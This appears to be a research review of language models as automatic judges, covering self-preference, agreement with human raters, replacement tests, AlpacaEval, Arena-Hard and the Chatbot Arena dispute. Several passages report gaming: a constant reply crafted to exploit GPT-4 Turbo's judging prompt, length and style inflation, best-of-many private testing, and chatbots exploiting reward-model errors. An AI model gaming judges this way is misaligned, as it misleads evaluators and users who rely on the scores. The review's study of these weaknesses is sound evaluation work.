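Uncertainty does not explain the bias well. A judge ranking at random would give its own answers an average rank of 4.5, near the middle of the list. Random ranking could explain some of the bias in the two Qwen models, whose answers the other models ranked near the bottom, but not the bias in GPT-5.6 Sol.

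The effect does not depend on names either. When Ansari and colleagues showed which model had written each answer, the bias fell slightly, by 0.09 places. The most likely explanation is that a model writes the kind of answer it also rates highly. This would fit the result of Chae and colleagues, whose story selections contained no writing for a model to prefer. A model would still be a poor choice to judge a contest it has entered. Doctors had not finished reviewing the medical answers, so it is unclear whether their ranking would be closer to a model's own or to the other judges'. Self-preference is not universal, since Zarei and colleagues found none in GPT-OSS-120b, the one model that both wrote and judged their summaries.

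### Open judges

GPT-4 was expensive to run at scale, and Zheng and colleagues cautioned that later versions might not reproduce its verdicts. A judge with public weights avoids that problem and can be much cheaper.

Zheng and colleagues tested Vicuna-13B as a judge. Without further training, it gave consistent verdicts in at most 16.2% of cases and often replied in a form that a program could not read. They then trained it on 20,000 user votes to output only a choice between the first answer, the second and a tie. Its consistency rose to 65.0%, the same as GPT-4's, and it matched 85.5% of users' votes when ties were left out.

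In 2023, other groups released PandaLM, JudgeLM and Prometheus, which are language models fine-tuned for judging. Prometheus also takes a rubric, a written list of criteria, as input, so users can change what it grades for.

General-purpose models have since caught up. *FairJudge* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested old and new judges on the PandaLM and JudgeLM test sets. The table gives the share of correct verdicts.

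| Judge | Kind | PandaLM test set (human labels) | JudgeLM test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| PandaLM-7B | Dedicated judge, 2023 | 65.8% | 67.4% |
| JudgeLM-7B | Dedicated judge, 2023 | 66.8% | 78.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | General-purpose | 70.1% | 72.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | General-purpose | 72.8% | 79.6% |
| FairJudge-8B | Dedicated judge, 2026 | 76.8% | 78.8% |

JudgeLM-7B beat Qwen3-8B only on JudgeLM's own test set, which suggests that some of its skill is specific to that kind of data. Special training can still help a newer model. Yang and colleagues built FairJudge from a general model that scored 69.6% on the human-labelled set. They trained it first on written judgments with explicit criteria, then on pairs of good and bad judgments in which only features such as order, length or formatting had changed. Finally, they rewarded it when the scores it gave two answers separately agreed with its choice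 between them.

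## Testing whether a judge agrees with people as well as people agree with each other

Much of the case for language models as judges rests on one comparison from 2023. Zheng and colleagues measured how often GPT-4 agreed with human raters about answers to the two-turn questions in MT-Bench, and how often the raters agreed with each other.

| Votes counted | GPT-4 and a person | Two people | Random guessing |
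|---|---|---|---|
| First turn, without ties | 85% | 81% | 50% |
| First turn, with ties | 66% | 63% | 33% |
| Second turn, without ties | 85% | 82% | 50% |
| Second turn, with ties | 66% | 67% | 33% |

The figures usually quoted, 85% agreement between GPT-4 and people and 81% between people, cover only comparisons in which both raters picked a winner. Ties include cases where GPT-4 changed its choice when the answers swapped places. Leaving out ties removed 36% of the first-turn comparisons between GPT-4 and a person, from 1,343 down to 859. With ties included, GPT-4's agreement with people was three percentage points higher than people's agreement with each other on first turns and one point lower on second turns.

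The raters were 58 people, mostly graduate students from more than ten universities, who earned $20 for judging 20 questions. Zheng and colleagues call them experts because they were more skilled than average crowd workers, not because they specialised in each question's subject. The raters' instructions resembled GPT-4's, with an added request to use the tie button sparingly. They could skip up to five questions and look at a reference solution for some mathematics and reasoning questions.

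Agreement also rose with the gap between the two chatbots, from about 70% when their win rates were similar to nearly 100% when one was far better. Almost anyone can see that a clear answer is better than a repetitive one, but choosing between two good answers is often a matter of taste. Many of the pairs were easy because the six chatbots ranged from GPT-4 to LLaMA-13B, which had no chatbot training. A developer comparing a new model with last month's version can expect a figure closer to 70%.

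Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) made a similar claim in *AlpacaFarm*. They wanted a cheap substitute for the people whose preferences developers use to train chatbots, so they built a pool of 13 judges from different models and prompts. The pool agreed with the majority vote of three people on 65% of pairs, while a fourth person agreed with that vote on 66%. The judges cost $12 per 1,000 comparisons, compared with $300 for people. Agreement was lower than on MT-Bench, probably because the same small model had written both answers in each pair. The people were Mechanical Turk workers. Of the 34 who took a qualification test, Dubois and colleagues kept the 16 who agreed with the researchers' own choices more than 70% of the time.

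### From equal agreement to replacement

The argument for replacing people is simple. If a judge agrees with people as often as they agree with each other, swapping a person for the judge costs nothing in quality and saves a lot of money. It only works if four things are true:

- Raw agreement measures what matters about a rater.
- The people in the study are the right people to agree with.
- A result from one task holds for other tasks.
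- The judge's disagreements with people do not lean in one direction.

### What raw agreement leaves out

Leaving out ties can make very different judges look equally good. Without ties, Claude-v1 matched GPT-4's 85% agreement with people on first-turn votes, despite its severe position bias. But that figure covered only 648 of Claude-v1's 1,341 comparisons. With ties included, its agreement was 54%, compared with 66% for GPT-4.

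Correcting for chance with the guessing rates in the table turns GPT-4's 85% agreement into a kappa of about 0.70 and its 66% into about 0.49. The 65% in AlpacaFarm becomes about 0.30.

A judge could also agree with people much more often than two people agree with each other. Suppose three people vote A, A and B. Only one of the three pairs agrees, but a judge that votes A agrees with two of the three people. Zheng and colleagues calculated that a judge that always sided with the majority would agree with individual raters on 90% of first-turn votes without ties and 81% with them. Both figures are generous, since each person's vote helps to decide the majority. With ties included, GPT-4's 66% agreement was about what one more graduate student would have achieved, but 15 points below what a judge that sided with the majority would have.

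A single overall figure can also hide where a judge goes wrong, so *Beyond correlation* (2024) splits items by how certain the human raters were. The invented figures below show why the split matters.

| Items | Two people agree | Judge and a person agree |
|---|---|---|
| Clear half | 95% | 87% |
| Close half | 52% | 60% |
| All | 73.5% | 73.5% |

On the close items, the judge agrees with people more often than they agree with each other, because it always chooses the answer that 60% of them prefer. On the clear ones, if people vote independently, it picks the wrong answer about 11% of the time, compared with under 3% for a person. The overall agreement rates are identical, but few users would want more errors on clear items in exchange for more agreement on close ones.

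Some items have more than one correct rating. Someone rating whether a sarcastic reply is rude may find both "yes" and "no" defensible, but a form with two boxes forces a choice. Two people with the same view can tick different boxes and count as disagreeing. Researchers can instead let raters mark every answer they consider acceptable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) examines how the results change with the way researchers collect ratings, combine them and measure agreement. The judge that ranked best under the usual methods performed 34% worse than the one chosen by a method that allowed for several correct ratings.

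### Agreement with which people

Three experts and five crowd workers rated SummEval's 1,600 news summaries, following the same instructions. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared the scores of one judge, Qwen2.5-32B, with both groups' ratings. Averaged over the four qualities rated, the judge's correlation was 0.55 with the experts and 0.04 with the crowd workers.

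The experts' ratings predicted the crowd workers' ratings no better than the judge's did, with correlations between 0.01 and 0.07, so a weak judge does not explain the second figure. From the smallest Qwen2.5 model to the largest in the study, the correlation with experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, but the correlation with crowd workers never exceeded 0.06. The crowd workers were not answering at random, since each one's ratings had a correlation of about 0.62 with the average of the other four.

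Which system wrote the summary accounted for 18% to 34% of the variation in the experts' ratings, but only about 1% of the variation in the crowd workers', which is no more than chance would produce. The crowd workers' ratings are therefore no use for ranking summarisation systems. They varied more with the source article. SummEval had also found almost no correlation between the two groups' ratings and relied on the experts'.

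Narayanan does not identify the cause. The experts rated the summaries twice and saw each other's first scores before the second round. The crowd workers rated them only once, so the groups differed in procedure as well as people. The usual check of whether raters within a group are consistent would not have revealed the problem. For coherence, the reliability of the average rating was 0.79 for the experts and 0.83 for the crowd workers, where 1 is perfect.

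In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) found the opposite pattern across more datasets. On tasks with graded ratings, every model they tested correlated more strongly with non-experts than with experts. But they compared groups of datasets, so the experts may have had harder tasks. Narayanan kept the summaries the same but used only one dataset. Neither result supports a general rule about whether a judge will agree more with experts or non-experts.

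For some questions, human preference is a poor standard because the raters may not know the right answer. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) built *JudgeBench* to test judges on such questions. They had GPT-4o answer difficult questions several times, checked the answers automatically, and kept the questions that had received both right and wrong answers. This gave 350 pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect answer, covering general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. Because the same model wrote both answers, a judge gets little help from differences in style.

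Tan and colleagues showed each judge the two answers in both orders and marked it wrong if its choice changed. Under this rule, a judge that picks at random but keeps its choice scores 50%, and one that picks at random each time scores 25%. GPT-4o scored 50.9% when simply asked to choose and 56.6% when told to write its own answer first. PandaLM, a model trained for judging, scored 13.1%. Models trained to reason at length before answering scored much higher, with o1-preview at 75.4% and o3-mini at 80.9%.

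By 2026, current models had nearly solved the test. Norman and colleagues reported a score of 95.6% for Claude Opus 4.6. Their score for GPT-4o is ten points higher than the best GPT-4o score from Tan and colleagues, so the two studies' scores are not directly comparable, but that difference is too small to explain the improvement.

A high score shows that a judge can detect GPT-4o's errors, but a stronger model's errors may be harder to detect. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged 64.3% of the GPT-4o pairs correctly, but only 44.8% of a second set that Tan and colleagues built from its own answers. They also found that judging was about as hard as solving, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 64.6% of the original problems. In coding, however, it solved 88.1% of the problems but judged only 64.3% of the pairs correctly.

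### From one task to another

Bavaresco and colleagues assembled JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of 20 datasets with human ratings and more than 70,000 items in all, and tested 11 models on it. JUDGE-BENCH is unrelated to JudgeBench. Where possible, the prompts used the instructions given to the human raters. The table compares GPT-4o with an estimate of how closely one person's ratings match the group's combined ratings.

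| Dataset | What raters judged | Measure | GPT-4o | One person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe-generation | Recipes | Correlation | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| QAGS | Factual consistency of summaries | Kappa | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| NewsRoom | News summaries | Correlation | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| WMT 2020, English to German | Translations | Correlation | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| Topical Chat | Conversation | Kappa | 0.05 | 0.58 |
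| DICES-990 | Safety of conversations | Kappa | −0.24 | 0.27 |

GPT-4o agreed with people well enough to replace a human rater of recipes, but not of conversations. On DICES-990, a set of conversations rated for safety, its kappa was negative, which means its agreement with people was worse than chance. Models sometimes refused to answer questions about safety, and Bavaresco and colleagues replaced the missing answers with random ones. Random answers would push kappa towards zero, so refusals don't explain the negative value.

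Asking models to reason step by step, adding examples and rewording the prompts did not systematically improve results. All the models matched people better on human-written text than on machine-written text, which is a problem because judges mostly evaluate the latter. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better on particular datasets. But results varied enough that a good result on chatbot answers is little evidence of how well a model will match people on, for instance, safety ratings.

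In several recent studies, model judges have agreed with people as well as people agree with each other, especially where raters have something definite to check. In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues (2025) had 54 models and three trained experts compare 1,994 answers with reference answers and score each one 0, 0.5 or 1. The experts' average kappa with each other was 0.80.

In that study, 36 models had a correlation of at least 0.80 with the experts' average score. A judge can have a high correlation while always scoring too harshly, so Han and colleagues also calculated each model's kappa with each expert. By this test, 27 of the 54 models were within or above the human range. The highest kappa was 0.81, for Mixtral 8x22B, an open model. The human range is uncertain because it comes from only three pairs of experts.

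In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used judges to assess formulas that models had proposed to fit scientific data. The three tasks were to check whether a formula met written scientific requirements, to compare its structure with that of a hidden formula, and to decide whether a model had reproduced a published formula from memory. On 135 items per judge, the kappas between the judges' verdicts and the majority verdict of five experts in the field were 0.82, 0.84 and 0.77, all within the range for pairs of experts. Using the majority as the target favours the judges somewhat, but these kappas are still high.

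### Errors in one direction

As with data labels, errors that favour one side can distort a comparison even when agreement is high. Suppose people prefer each of two chatbots half the time and a judge disagrees with them on 15% of votes. Each chatbot's win rate stays at 50% if the disagreements are split evenly, but if they all favour one chatbot, its win rate rises to 65%.

Something like this may have happened in AlpacaFarm, where Dubois and colleagues compared ChatGPT's answers with those of an earlier OpenAI model. People preferred ChatGPT 52.9% of the time, while the pool of judges preferred it 61.4% of the time, even though the pool matched the human majority about as well as a person did. Human votes are noisier, which pulls win rates towards 50%, so bias probably explains only part of the gap.

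A judge can also differ from people by being too consistent. A single human vote differed from the majority about 35% of the time, while repeated GPT-4 votes did so only 10% of the time. When Dubois and colleagues trained chatbots on human preferences, quality rose and then fell as the chatbots began to exploit errors in the reward model. When GPT-4 supplied both the training preferences and the final evaluation, quality appeared to keep rising, so a researcher relying on it would have concluded that training could continue for much longer. To reproduce the human pattern, Dubois and colleagues used a pool of varied judges and flipped 25% of the votes at random. GPT-4 alone agreed with people slightly more often than the pool did, so agreement was a poor guide to which was the better substitute for them in this experiment.

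Repeated runs don't reveal a judge's constant scoring errors, just as they don't reveal position bias. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had two models give each of 300 answers a score out of 100, three times each. Llama 3 8B gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen2.5 7B did so for 92.3%. But their scores had correlations of only 0.28 and 0.34 with the average of nine human raters, and were 23 and 9.5 points too high on average. Disagreement among the raters can't explain this, because their average correlation with each other was 0.97. Both judges are small and several generations old, and the answers came from a very weak model, so the size of the errors is weak evidence about current judges.

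### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turn the question of replacement into a statistical test for a particular task:

1. At least three people label a random sample of items, and the model labels the same items. Calderon and colleagues suggest 50 to 100 items.
2. The researcher sets one person aside. For each item, the researcher measures how closely the model's label matches those of the remaining people, and does the same for the person set aside. For categories, the measure is the share of the remaining people who gave the same label. For numerical scores, it is the typical distance from theirs.
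3. The researcher calculates $\rho^f$, the share of items on which the model did at least as well as the person, and $\rho^h$, the share on which the person did at least as well as the model. Draws count towards both.
4. A one-sided test checks whether the results are strong enough to reject the hypothesis that the model is too far behind:

$$H_0:\ \rho^f \le \rho^h - \varepsilon$$

5. The researcher repeats steps 2 to 4 for each person, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

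The allowance $\varepsilon$ accounts for the model's lower cost. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts, whose time costs most.

Suppose the model and the person do equally well on 70 of 100 items, the model does better on 12 and the person does better on 18. Then $\rho^f$ is 0.82 and $\rho^h$ is 0.88. With an allowance of 0.2, the model wins, because a gap of 0.06 is significantly smaller than 0.2 (*p* is about 0.006). With an allowance of 0.1, it doesn't (*p* is about 0.23). A model can therefore pass while being somewhat worse than the people it replaces.

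Calderon and colleagues tested six models from 2024 on ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with some form of prompt. But no model passed on MT-Bench with a plain prompt, even with an allowance of 0.2. This does not refute the 2023 comparison, because the MT-Bench sample had only about two raters per item. Setting one aside often left a single person to compare with, and a test with so little data can easily miss a real match. Still, by the test's standard, the results on this part of the best-known dataset do not justify replacing human raters with a model.

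No model passed on SummEval with a plain prompt either. Adding four labelled examples to the prompt raised the share of annotators that GPT-4o-mini beat from 0 to 0.77 on average. Results also varied within a single task. On images of skin lesions, every model that could process images passed when judging colours but struggled with shapes.

Passing the test justifies using that model with that prompt, on that task, in place of another annotator like those in the sample. It does not show that the labels are correct. A model can pass by doing better than careless annotators, so Calderon and colleagues ask researchers to report how well the annotators agreed and to set a smaller allowance if agreement was low. With three annotators, a model can also lose to one of them and still pass, which matters if that person represents a minority view. Baumann and colleagues found that labels from a model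 that passes can still lead to false conclusions in later analysis.

The original test requires the same people to label every item, which is rare in large crowdsourced datasets. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws a random sample of items with three human labels for each, replaces one label per item with the model's, and recalculates agreement corrected for chance. By default, the model may increase disagreement by at most 10%. If human agreement is 0.60, for example, disagreement may rise from 0.40 to 0.44, so agreement with the model included must stay above 0.56. The model passes if it stays within the limit in at least 95% of the samples.

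Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset (35%) with the default prompt, and in 95 (47%) with the best of five prompting methods for each combination. The second figure is probably a little high, because the best of five results is partly due to chance. Whether a model passed depended mainly on the task. In many of the passing cases, adding the model's labels increased agreement. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2, because below that people's judgments have too little in common for a model to match.

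## Ranking models with an automatic judge

The best-known ranking of chatbots comes from human votes. On Chatbot Arena, which LMSYS opened in April 2023, a visitor writes a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models chosen by the site, and votes. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) lists the four options: A is better, B is better, tie, or both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. By early 2024 it had collected more than 240,000 votes, and *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports that these agreed well with expert raters' votes.

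The site first rated language models with Elo, the system used in chess, and then switched to the Bradley–Terry model. The site scales the fitted scores so that a language model with a 100-point lead has a 64% chance of winning a vote, and one with a 400-point lead has a 91% chance.

A new model can take weeks or months to collect enough votes on the Arena, which is too slow for a developer comparing weekly versions. Automatic rankings replace the Arena's visitors with a judge and the visitors' prompts with a fixed list, but their makers have to show that the judge ranks models as people would. They nearly always do this by correlating their ranking with the Arena's, because the Arena has the largest public collection of human preferences and covers most of the same models. This system-level check measures agreement with the Arena's ranking, including any errors caused by faulty votes.

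### AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval grew out of AlpacaFarm and uses 805 fixed instructions. For each one, the judge (a version of GPT-4 Turbo) reads the new model's answer and a baseline answer, also from GPT-4 Turbo, in random order and gives a probability that the new model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, so a model with probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2 on three instructions would have a win rate of 50%. Because every model is compared with the same baseline, adding a model to the leaderboard takes only 805 verdicts.

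AlpacaEval's builders did not correct for length at first, because people in their data also preferred longer answers. The lack of a correction became a problem once developers began competing for places on the leaderboard. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) told models either to be concise or to answer in as much detail as possible. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own normal answers was 22.9% when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to be detailed. Claude 2.1 scored 24.4% when told to be detailed, higher than the 15.8% that the June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored with its normal answers.

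### Length control

Dubois and colleagues wanted to estimate what the win rate would be if both models' answers were equally long. They fit a regression that predicts the judge's verdict from the model, the length difference and the prompt:

$$P(m \text{ beats } b) = \text{logistic}\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m-\theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi_{m,b}\tanh(d/\sigma)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{prompt}}\Big)$$

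Here $m$ is the new model, $b$ is the baseline, $d$ is how much longer the new model's answer is, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of that difference, and $\gamma_x$ describes how hard prompt $x$ is for the baseline. The tanh function flattens out, so an answer three standard deviations longer gets only about 1.3 times the effect of an answer one standard deviation longer. The length-controlled win rate is the average of the probabilities for each prompt, recalculated with the length term set to zero.

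Suppose a model has a model term of −0.4 and a length coefficient $\phi$ of 1, and both of its answers are one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The length term is then tanh(1), or about 0.76.

| Prompt | Model term | Length term | Prompt term | Predicted win | Predicted win at equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | −0.4 | 0.76 | 0.3 | 66% | 48% |
| Second | −0.4 | 0.76 | −0.3 | 52% | 33% |
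| Average | | | | 59% | 40% |

The model seems to beat the baseline but loses to it once length is taken out.

On the real leaderboard, length control raised Spearman's correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, an improvement just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.07). The increase suggests that the judge favored long answers more than the Arena's voters did, since removing a bias they fully shared would have lowered the correlation. Length control also narrowed the range of GPT-4 Turbo's scores between concise and detailed answers to 41.9–51.6%.

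Longer answers kept some of their advantage after the correction. Claude 2.1's detailed answers scored 30.3%, about the same as GPT-4's normal answers at 30.2%. That may be fair, because detailed answers may contain more useful information. The correction may also remove credit that longer answers deserved, because the regression cannot separate the judge's preference for length from real differences in quality.

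A developer could also exploit the length correction by truncating answers that would lose anyway, so that the regression attributes the losses to their length. With GPT-4's answers, this turned a win rate of 3.7% into a length-controlled win rate of 25.9%. Dubois and colleagues added a penalty on large length coefficients, which lowered the length-controlled rate to 12.2%.

### Arena-Hard

AlpacaEval's instructions are fairly simple, and strong models all handle them well. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, built Arena-Hard from the harder prompts that people had typed into Chatbot Arena:

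1. They took 200,000 prompts, removed duplicates, long conversations and text not in English, and had a program sort the rest into about 4,000 topics.
2. GPT-4 Turbo gave each prompt one point for each of seven qualities, such as being specific, needing expert knowledge and requiring problem-solving.
3. They dropped prompts with fewer than 6 points and topics that averaged below 5. "Flirty texting strategies" is an example of a low-scoring topic, and mathematical proofs score high.
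4. They drew two prompts from each of 250 remaining topics, which made 500.
5. For each prompt, the judge writes its own answer, then compares the new model's answer with one from an early GPT-4 on a five-point scale. It does this in both orders, so each model gets 1,000 verdicts, at a cost of about $20.
6. A program fits a Bradley–Terry model to the verdicts and reports each model's win rate against the baseline.

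When every comparison involves the same baseline, a Bradley–Terry fit puts models in the same order as their plain win rates. The fit is useful here because it lets Li, Chiang and colleagues add terms for length, headings, bold text and lists, much as in length-controlled AlpacaEval. Telling Llama 3.1 70B to give more detail raised its score from 44.5 to 53.5 without these terms, but lowered it from 41.7 to 39.8 with them.

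Correlation with Chatbot Arena's ranking does not measure how often a benchmark can tell two models apart. Arena-Hard gave non-overlapping confidence intervals for 87.4% of pairs among 20 leading models. MT-Bench did so for 22.6%, although its ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.90 with Chatbot Arena's.

Arena-Hard's headline correlation with the Arena's human ranking was 98.6%. Both rankings correct for style, and the human one uses only hard English prompts, which resemble Arena-Hard's. Against the Arena's general English ranking, with no style correction, the correlation was 93.2%. On the same 20 models, length-controlled AlpacaEval's correlation was 91.9% in the general comparison and 88.1% in the style-corrected one. "Length-Controlled AlpacaEval" had reported 98% on a wider range of models, which is easier to rank.

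The choice of judge mattered more than any of this. Arena-Hard's correlation with the general ranking fell to 77.0% with Claude 3 Opus as the judge and to 70.5% with Llama 3 70B. Combining GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro as judges raised the correlation to 96.5% and reduced GPT-4 Turbo's slight bias towards OpenAI's models.

### High scores without better answers

In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) entered a program that gives the same uninformative reply to every question. They wrote the reply to exploit how GPT-4 Turbo processes a judging prompt, without using the benchmarks' questions.

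| Benchmark | Constant reply | Best verified model, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| Arena-Hard | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench, first turn | 9.55 | 8.96 |

The constant reply's win rate was 76.9% before length control, which raised it further by giving the reply extra credit for being short. Replies that merely contained self-praise or a request to win had win rates below 1%, so GPT-4 Turbo did not reward every attempt at manipulation. Anyone who read a few of the answers would have noticed the fraud, which is a good reason to publish them. Zheng, Pang and colleagues worry more about subtler versions that look like real answers.

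A developer can also benefit from the judge's preference for long answers without cheating. Before length control, a small Mistral model tuned by the company Snorkel had a win rate of 34.9% on AlpacaEval, ahead of Claude 3 Opus at 29.0%. The Snorkel model generated 16 answers to each prompt and kept the one that a preference model scored highest, and its answers were nearly twice as long as Claude's. With length control, it scored 30.0% and Claude scored 40.4%. Dubois and colleagues found that scores fell most among open models that developers had trained on preferences, as one would expect if some had learned to write the long answers the judge favored.

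Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, tested what else the judge rewards. They made one kind of change at a time to all the answers of a model that did well on Arena-Hard, then had GPT-4o-mini judge them again.

| Change to every answer | Fall in score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, with bland wording | 8% |
| One important fact made false | 13% |
| Compressed as far as possible | 63% |
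| Rewritten in an obnoxious, sarcastic tone | 96% |

The judge penalized a rude tone far more than a false statement. The comparison is a little unfair, since sarcasm runs through the whole answer while the false fact may take up one sentence, and most people would also reject an obnoxious assistant. But a fall of 13% is small when every answer contains a serious error. The best judges of 2026 would probably penalize such errors more.

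Feuer and colleagues also had four judges rate answers separately for style, completeness, correctness, safety and conciseness. Across models, the overall score had a correlation of 0.999 with style, 0.88 with correctness and 0.11 with conciseness. The altered answers are better evidence that style drives the verdict than these correlations, which could also arise if a judge decides which answer it prefers and then rates its style to match.

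For eight leading models, Arena-Hard's scores had a correlation of 0.81 with the Arena's, which come from human votes. Arena-Hard's correlations with HELM and LiveBench, two collections of questions with known answers, were 0.40 and 0.51, while the Arena's were 0.68 and 0.65. Human votes are therefore an imperfect guide to how accurately a model answers questions, and in this small sample the automatic judge's scores were a worse guide.

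### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

By 2025 the Arena mattered outside research. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, wrote that people were using its scores to evaluate billions of dollars of investment. That April, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranked high on the leaderboard, but the ranked version differed from the one Meta had released.

Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) published *The Leaderboard Illusion*, an audit of 243 models and about 2 million votes. Several of them worked at Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard. Their main complaint was that a few companies could test many versions privately and publish only the best score. They counted 10 private versions from Google, and 27 that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4.

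Picking the best of several scores inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good. If $\hat\beta_k$ is the measured score of version $k$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\hat\beta_1,\dots,\hat\beta_N)\big] > \mathbb{E}[\hat\beta_k]$$

because the highest score probably also had the luckiest votes. Singh and colleagues tried this by submitting the same Cohere model twice. It scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models landed between the two. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

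LMArena's operators replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. They said the 17-point difference is within the margin of error, which was about 20 points for each score, and they are clearly right. They also estimated that picking the best of 50 tests adds about 11 points after 3,000 votes, far less than the 50 to 100 points that Singh and colleagues give for 10 to 20 versions. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note on the simulation behind the larger estimate, argues that the estimate depends entirely on how much the simulated versions vary, which Singh and colleagues chose.

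A rough calculation supports the operators' figure for equally good versions. With 3,000 votes, the standard error of a score is about 6 points, and the best of 50 equally good versions will on average score 2.25 standard errors, or 14 points, too high. New votes after release then gradually remove this error.

However, the two sides disagree about choosing among versions that really differ. A company can write a chatty version and a terse one, see which voters like, and release it. New votes will not remove that gain, because voters do prefer that version. The company behind the site, now called Arena, regards this as a benchmark helping developers find their best model. Singh and colleagues regard it as fitting a model to the Arena's voters instead of making it better in general. The findings of Feuer and colleagues make that worry reasonable.

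Singh and colleagues also objected that large companies receive most of the prompts and votes, which the companies can use for training. They estimated that OpenAI's and Google's models had each received about 20%. The operators replied that open models got 40.9% of the votes, not the 8.8% they said the audit reported. Much of that gap comes from different definitions of "open", since the audit counts 8.9% for fully open-source models and another 29.7% for models with public weights.

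To test how much Arena data helps, Singh and colleagues trained a model on mixtures with increasing shares of it. The model's win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% with 70%, while other tests showed little benefit. The Arena's operators pointed out that the experiment used an automatic judge and so shows nothing about human votes. But it does show that a company with access to the Arena's prompts can raise its model's position in an automatic ranking built from them.

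The operators said their policy on private testing had been public since March 2024 and that any company could submit as many versions as the site had room for. They promised to state this explicitly and to mark retired models. They also promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, they would label its model's score provisional until the model had received 2,000 new votes.

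### Grading in 2026

Many leading benchmarks of 2026 use a model judge for a narrower task than stating a preference. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from many fields, has the judge check whether a response matches a reference answer. Under the official prompt, which *Eigen-Agent* (2025) reproduces, the judge extracts the final answer from the response, explains any difference from the reference, and writes yes or no. It may not solve the problem itself or argue for another answer.

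An automatic judge is useful for ranking models because the same answer can take many forms. The instructions for question reviewers in *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) warn that exact matching sometimes marked correct answers wrong. In *MemFlow* (2026), a study of memory in small models, every system scored between 0.07% and 5.1% under exact matching, while GPT-4o-mini, acting as the judge, accepted between 9.6% and 74.3% of answers.

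Even matching leaves room for judgment. In *MemFlow*, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini disagreed on 14.3% of 300 answers, mostly because GPT-4o was more lenient. According to the paper, changing the judge should raise all scores equally and leave the ranking unchanged, but that holds only if the lenient judge favours no system's way of writing. *JFinBench* (2026), built from Japanese finance exams, tested this by regrading everything with another company's model and got closely matching scores. By contrast, *Mr.LHDR* (2026), a test of research agents, relies on one model's verdicts with no human check.

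A judge that compares answers with a reference answer also repeats any error in the reference. *HLE-Verified* (2026) therefore rechecks and revises the questions and answers in Humanity's Last Exam.

Code needs a different mixture. FrontierCode, from the company Cognition, asks whether the people who maintain a software project would accept a model's change to it. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, divide the grading as follows:

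| What the grader checks | How | Role of a language model |
|---|---|---|
| The change solves the problem | Runs prepared tests | Adapts tests to different names or wording on complex tasks |
| Nothing else breaks, and the code meets the project's automatic style checks | Runs commands | None |
| The model's own tests are meaningful | Runs them on the old code, where they must fail | None |
| The change touches only what it needs to | Limits files and lines changed | Sometimes checks where a change falls within a file |
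| The code is readable and well designed | Compares it with a written criterion | Gives a score, which must reach a threshold |

Some criteria are blockers, and a solution that fails one scores zero. In one task, the maintainer had set a blocker requiring the model to send every warning through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning but printed the remaining lines directly. The program's output was the same, so a test of the output would pass, but the code would break if someone later changed where warnings go.

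People therefore still do much of the work, but before any model takes the test. Maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task. They checked their criteria by trying to make bad solutions pass and good ones fail, and wrote four solutions of different quality to check that the scores spread out. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, still gives a zero to any solution that fails a blocker, and applies stricter criteria to larger tasks. It separates models better than the previous version: six models that had scored between 47.0% and 54.6% scored between 23.9% and 45.5% on the new one.

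The main reason for this effort is that tests alone pass too many solutions. In *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), maintainers reviewed AI-written changes that had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, an older coding benchmark. They would have rejected about half, even after an adjustment for inconsistency in their own decisions. Unlike human programmers, the agents had no chance to respond to comments. Experts also write the criteria for HealthBench, where a model grades answers to medical questions.

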